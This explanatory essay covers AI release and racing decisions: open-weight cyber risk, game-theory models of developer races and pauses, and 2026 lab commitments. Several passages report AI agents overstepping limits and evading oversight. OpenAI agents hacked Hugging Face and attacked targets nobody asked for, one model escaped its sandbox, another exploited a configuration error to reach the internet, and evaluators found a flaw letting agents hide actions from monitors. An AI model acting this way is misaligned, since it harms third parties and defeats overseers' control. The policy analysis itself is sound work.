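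Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. The software developer jyn acknowledges this motive but believes the warning is right. AISI, which sells no models, makes a similar argument. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, but publishing the weights removes these options permanently.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, also doubts that defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. On this view, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, even if the defender uses it equally well.

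### The case for openness

Defenders cannot always rely on closed models in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and the investigators had no time to negotiate special access.

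Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It argues that an open world also needs "an open shield". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems built to stop one attack can prevent millions more. Both companies benefit from the spread of open models, but so could a small software project with no privileged access to a closed model.

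Open weights also help researchers and businesses. AISI says that some safety research requires access to the weights, and that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone else. The lower prices of open models put pressure on developers of closed ones. Because nobody can change or withdraw a downloaded model, its users depend less on the company that made it.

This last advantage affects how concentrated power becomes. If a few companies or governments control all the best models, they can decide who uses them and for what. Norms of restraint among developers could strengthen that control, just as deference among mafia bosses would strengthen their cartel. However, open release doesn't spread power evenly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which proposes legal protection for American open-weight developers, calls Chinese laboratories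 the global default for such models. Users can run those models independently but may still rely on the same few companies for the next version.

Some benefits of AI for security don't require open weights. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Limited access helped Mozilla before attackers had anything comparable. The case for openness is stronger for defenders to whom a closed developer would never have given access.

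### If someone else will release it anyway

TraeAI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. If another developer will publish an equal model in four months, publishing now brings both the harm and the benefits forward by four months. The later release reduces the net harm that publishing now causes, but it cannot make a harmful release beneficial. For example, a release that does 10 units of harm and 6 units of good each month does 16 units of net harm over those four months.

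It can also persuade every developer to publish its model. Suppose developers A, B, C and D will have equally dangerous models in months 0, 3, 6 and 9. Once anyone publishes one, the world suffers 10 units of harm a month until month 12, when defenders are ready. The first developer to publish gains 40 units from new customers. Each developer publishes if its own gain is greater than the harm its release adds.

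| Developer | Month ready | Total harm if it publishes | Total harm if it waits and the next one publishes | Harm it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 0 (no one is left) | 30 |

D would publish, because it would gain 40 and add 30 units of harm. C foresees this, so it would publish too, and so would B. A therefore publishes immediately. The world suffers 120 units of harm for a gain of 40, even though each developer correctly calculated the effect of its own decision.

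This result depends on self-interest. If A didn't care which company earned the 40 units, it would hold back, because publishing first would only move that gain from B to A and add 30 units of harm.

Restraining D would change the other developers' decisions. If a penalty of more than 10 units made D hold back, a release by C would add 60 units of harm instead of 30, so C would hold back too. B's release would then add 90 units and A's 120, so neither would publish. But this works only if developers give enough weight to harm suffered by others. A developer that counted only a quarter of that harm would publish whatever its rivals did.

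A also has to be very confident that B will publish. Suppose B publishes in month 3 with probability p, and otherwise nobody does before month 12. A's release then adds 30p + 120(1 − p) units of harm, which is below 40 only if p is greater than about 89%. The more developers withhold or weaken their models, the harder it is for any of them to be that confident.

DeepSeek has written a version of the counterfactual argument into its own rules, which it published in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes three levels:

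- If a model is less capable than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights.
- If it equals or exceeds the best open model but is below the world frontier, DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks, test the model without safeguards, and explicitly approve the release. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
- If it reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can document an adequate safety margin.

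The lowest level follows the best-shot rule, since a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. The limit for automatic approval also rises whenever any developer publishes a more capable model, so one careless release would raise the limit for DeepSeek's later models.

### What would show that a release did net harm

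The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more attackers can achieve with the new model than with the tools they already had. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and succeed in 10% of them with the best existing tools, and in 15% with the new model. The release adds 50 successful attacks a month, not 150. If it also helps defenders stop 30 attacks a month that they could not otherwise have stopped, the net increase is 20. If it helps them stop 60, successful attacks fall by 10 a month.

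Evidence that criminals use a model doesn't measure how much more they can do with it than without it. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports early signs of criminal interest in GLM-5.2. In both cases the attackers might have managed almost as well with an older model. Benchmarks have a different weakness, since they test what a model can do by itself. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders.

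A better test would randomly assign people with similar skills to use either the new model or the best existing tools, and have them attack or defend isolated computer networks. The comparison should include closed models, with the safeguards that real users face. If the new model helped attackers much more than defenders, and attacks of the same kind increased after its release, there would be a strong case that publishing it had done harm.

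The time defenders need matters as much as the uplift. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. If defenders get a closed model at launch and need nine months to find flaws and install fixes, a lag of four to seven months leaves them exposed for two to five months. Z.ai's delay would shorten that exposure by two weeks if defenders used the time.

Finding flaws may no longer be the slowest part of securing software. A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and Anthropic warns that AI has made the period before users install the fix more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Researchers could record how many organisations had installed a fix after one, three and six months, and when attackers first exploited the flaw. If most attacks came after an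 open model's release and before most organisations had installed the fix, delaying the release longer would probably have prevented some of them.

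## AI developers: building or halting the most capable systems

Keeping a model's weights secret stops attackers from copying the model, but it doesn't help if the developer loses control of it. People worry most about losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at virtually every kind of mental work. If no developer could control such a system, building it would be the harmful act, whether or not anyone published it.

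### The claim that any builder would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any company or state builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

Their reasoning starts from how developers make modern AI, which is by training a system until it performs well rather than writing its goals line by line. A system that performs well in training may still be pursuing something its developers never intended. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep people alive and could defeat any attempt to stop it. Developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

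If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, building it is an almost pure best-shot bad. One developer is enough, nobody can undo the result, and a careful builder does as much harm as a careless one. But there is no free driver, because the builder dies too. Even a selfish government that believed them would refuse to build it, whatever its rivals did. The danger comes from those who don't believe them, so Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban backed by monitoring of large collections of computer chips.

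### Gradual harm and better builders

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, giving societies time to notice failures and strengthen their defences. On this view, no single decision to build a system determines the outcome. Harms from many systems add up, so each developer's restraint reduces the total a little.

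Gradual harm may still be hard to contain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans lose control, even if every system does what its users want.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the assumption that the builder makes no difference, and criticises people who think of building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he is right, a careful developer that stops may do harm by letting a worse one build the most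 capable systems.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, profits from building AI, and his critics want more evidence that careful building is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts that it is enough without explaining why. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe building was impossible, but thezvi sees no reason to trust that the company would find out in time.

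Recent incidents do not settle the question. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is consistent with people being able to contain the harm. But the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

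### Where the curse fits and where it fails

Developers disagree about these risks, and the least worried can go ahead, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model. People within the companies also disagree. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

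But developers gain from going ahead, so their estimates of the risk may be too low on average. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers also use similar training methods and read the same research, so they may make the same errors. Shared errors weaken the curse but also make agreement among developers less reassuring, as the earlier calculation showed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about those methods, every developer could be making the same mistake.

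The unilateralist's curse model fails most clearly when each developer thinks its own system would be safer than its rivals'. In the model, an actor's decision matters only if everyone else declines to act, and their refusal is evidence that the actor is mistaken. But a developer that expects its rivals to build anyway thinks its decision matters because its system could take the place of a more dangerous one.

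Suppose a developer believes that its superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 30%. If catastrophe is its only concern, it should build if it thinks the rival is more than 33% likely to build otherwise. If the true risk from its own system is 25%, it should build only if that likelihood is above 83%. Modest overconfidence therefore makes building look justified in many more situations. Several developers can each believe they are the safest, although at most one of them is right.

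### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyse this competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

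Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win and expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the other team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to receive. Overtaking is not worthwhile if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces the risk to 40%.

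More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is complete, and each team knows only its own capability, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 91% with ten. Knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams did not know even their own capabilities, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50%.

In this model somebody always builds the system, and enough caution removes all the risk. It therefore shows how competition erodes safety if the system can be built safely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no level of caution is enough, and the only useful decision is not to enter the race.

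### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe harms each state by C. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to an enemy.

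Let σ measure how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Racing gives a state a speed advantage of B = 0.15/σ over a rival that pauses. For two equally capable states, the conditions for pausing are:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B))/2 − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1)/2 − 1

The table gives the smallest C that meets each condition, using the values of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

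| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between these values, either outcome is stable, because each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause and would race if it did not. A smaller prize for winning and greater uncertainty about the race both make pausing more attractive.

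Unequal states may choose differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the stronger state has an 88% chance of winning if both follow the same policy. The stronger state will pause even though the weaker one races. This raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%, because the state that paused will probably still win.

In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence, but slowly and without risk, so the result supports slower development more directly than it supports a ban. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a stable pause less likely. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, they cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, but none of these required a government to give up much. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future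 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

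They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste would increase the risks of loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. They also lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead might not let a state dominate its rivals, who could steal its model or sabotage its computers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

However, with these payoffs racing never does worse than holding back. Both yield 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the rival to race. If the rival would race 40% of the time against a state that held back, restraint is the better choice only if the rival would race more than 60% of the time against a state that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the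 exact numbers, but the argument depends on an effect of roughly this kind.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if the United States were about to acquire powerful AI first. Other states might attack to stop it, so it could try to reassure them that it would never use such AI to threaten their survival. But the rewards for breaking this promise might exceed any penalty, and a later government might have different intentions. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work if rivals were unsure that the United States would gain such power or want to abuse it. Their analysis weakens the case for letting the best-intentioned country build first, because its rivals have to judge its intentions too.

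### What one developer's restraint buys

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. If one developer stops, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37.0%, and the average wait grows from about 2.5 years to 2.7.

This assumes that the other nine carry on as before. The table shows what happens if they respond, and what happens if the tenth developer stays but reduces its own risk to 1%.

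| Yearly risk from each of the other nine | Tenth stops | Tenth continues at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30.7% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 37.0% | 37.6% |
| 6% | 42.7% | 43.3% |

A careful tenth developer's effect on the others matters far more than whether it stays. If stopping sets an example that lowers the risk from each of the others to 4%, it does about three times as much good as in the simple calculation. If the developer's staff and customers move to less careful companies and the risk from each rises to 6%, stopping makes the world more dangerous than before.

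Amodei's case for building depends on this kind of influence. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and thezvi points out that recruits may name the practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

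Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. His critic thezvi thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because even the safest current practices are inadequate and a company can set an example from second place. In the table, the influence isn't worth it if Anthropic's presence adds more to its rivals' risk, by pushing them to go faster, than its example removes.

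The calculation also leaves out delay. The capability of the world's most advanced system follows the best-shot rule, so one developer's pause delays progress only if that developer is in the lead. If a company four weeks ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six weeks, and the rival carries on, the next advance comes four weeks late. A company in third place could stop altogether without delaying that advance, unless others followed its example.

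The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now. He believes an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its commitment to pause development in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable for a single company, since a pause without a lead barely delays progress at the frontier. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause when the race was closest, which is when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the greatest danger.

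OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used the pause to have AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

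These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay even when no law requires it. OpenAI's leaders say in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But a company has its own reasons to stop after an incident, such as protecting its reputation, so its pauses are weaker evidence that it would hold back because of a danger it had not yet seen.

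On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. His essay links to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and sets out three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
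- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing it required little of them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to actually slowing down.

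On 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his first essay.

Anthropic's next step is a better test of voluntary restraint because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, which UA.News says will make up for part of the delay.

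Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Yet Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much longer a developer might wait if its rivals had to wait too, although Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments.

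### Binding every developer

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law mainly because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. This is the problem of weakest-link restraint. His proposals include risk assessments, embedded evaluators and mandatory tests, and would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

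David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could afford to comply and small firms could not. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which would protect most small firms but not those trying to reach the frontier. A rule can also benefit established companies and still prevent harm, so the danger could be real even if Sacks is right.

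Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't set the initial limit or a penalty, or specify who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

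OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing how capable rivals are can make a race more dangerous. Publishing these figures is more likely to help if developers also learn whether their rivals are being careful, which requires access to the rivals' safety work.

Outside evaluators can provide some of that information. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. According to thezvi, laboratories have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

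In an earlier proposal, *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have known what its rivals were doing in September. It would also make admitting a failure less damaging for a developer, because competitors could not use the pause to overtake it.

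Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. thezvi responds by asking whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If his main concern is that China would continue, a reliable way to check that it had stopped could change his mind. If he would refuse even a verified pause because he values the benefits of AI and thinks Anthropic can build it safely, then the dispute is about the technology itself, and no agreement among rivals would settle it.
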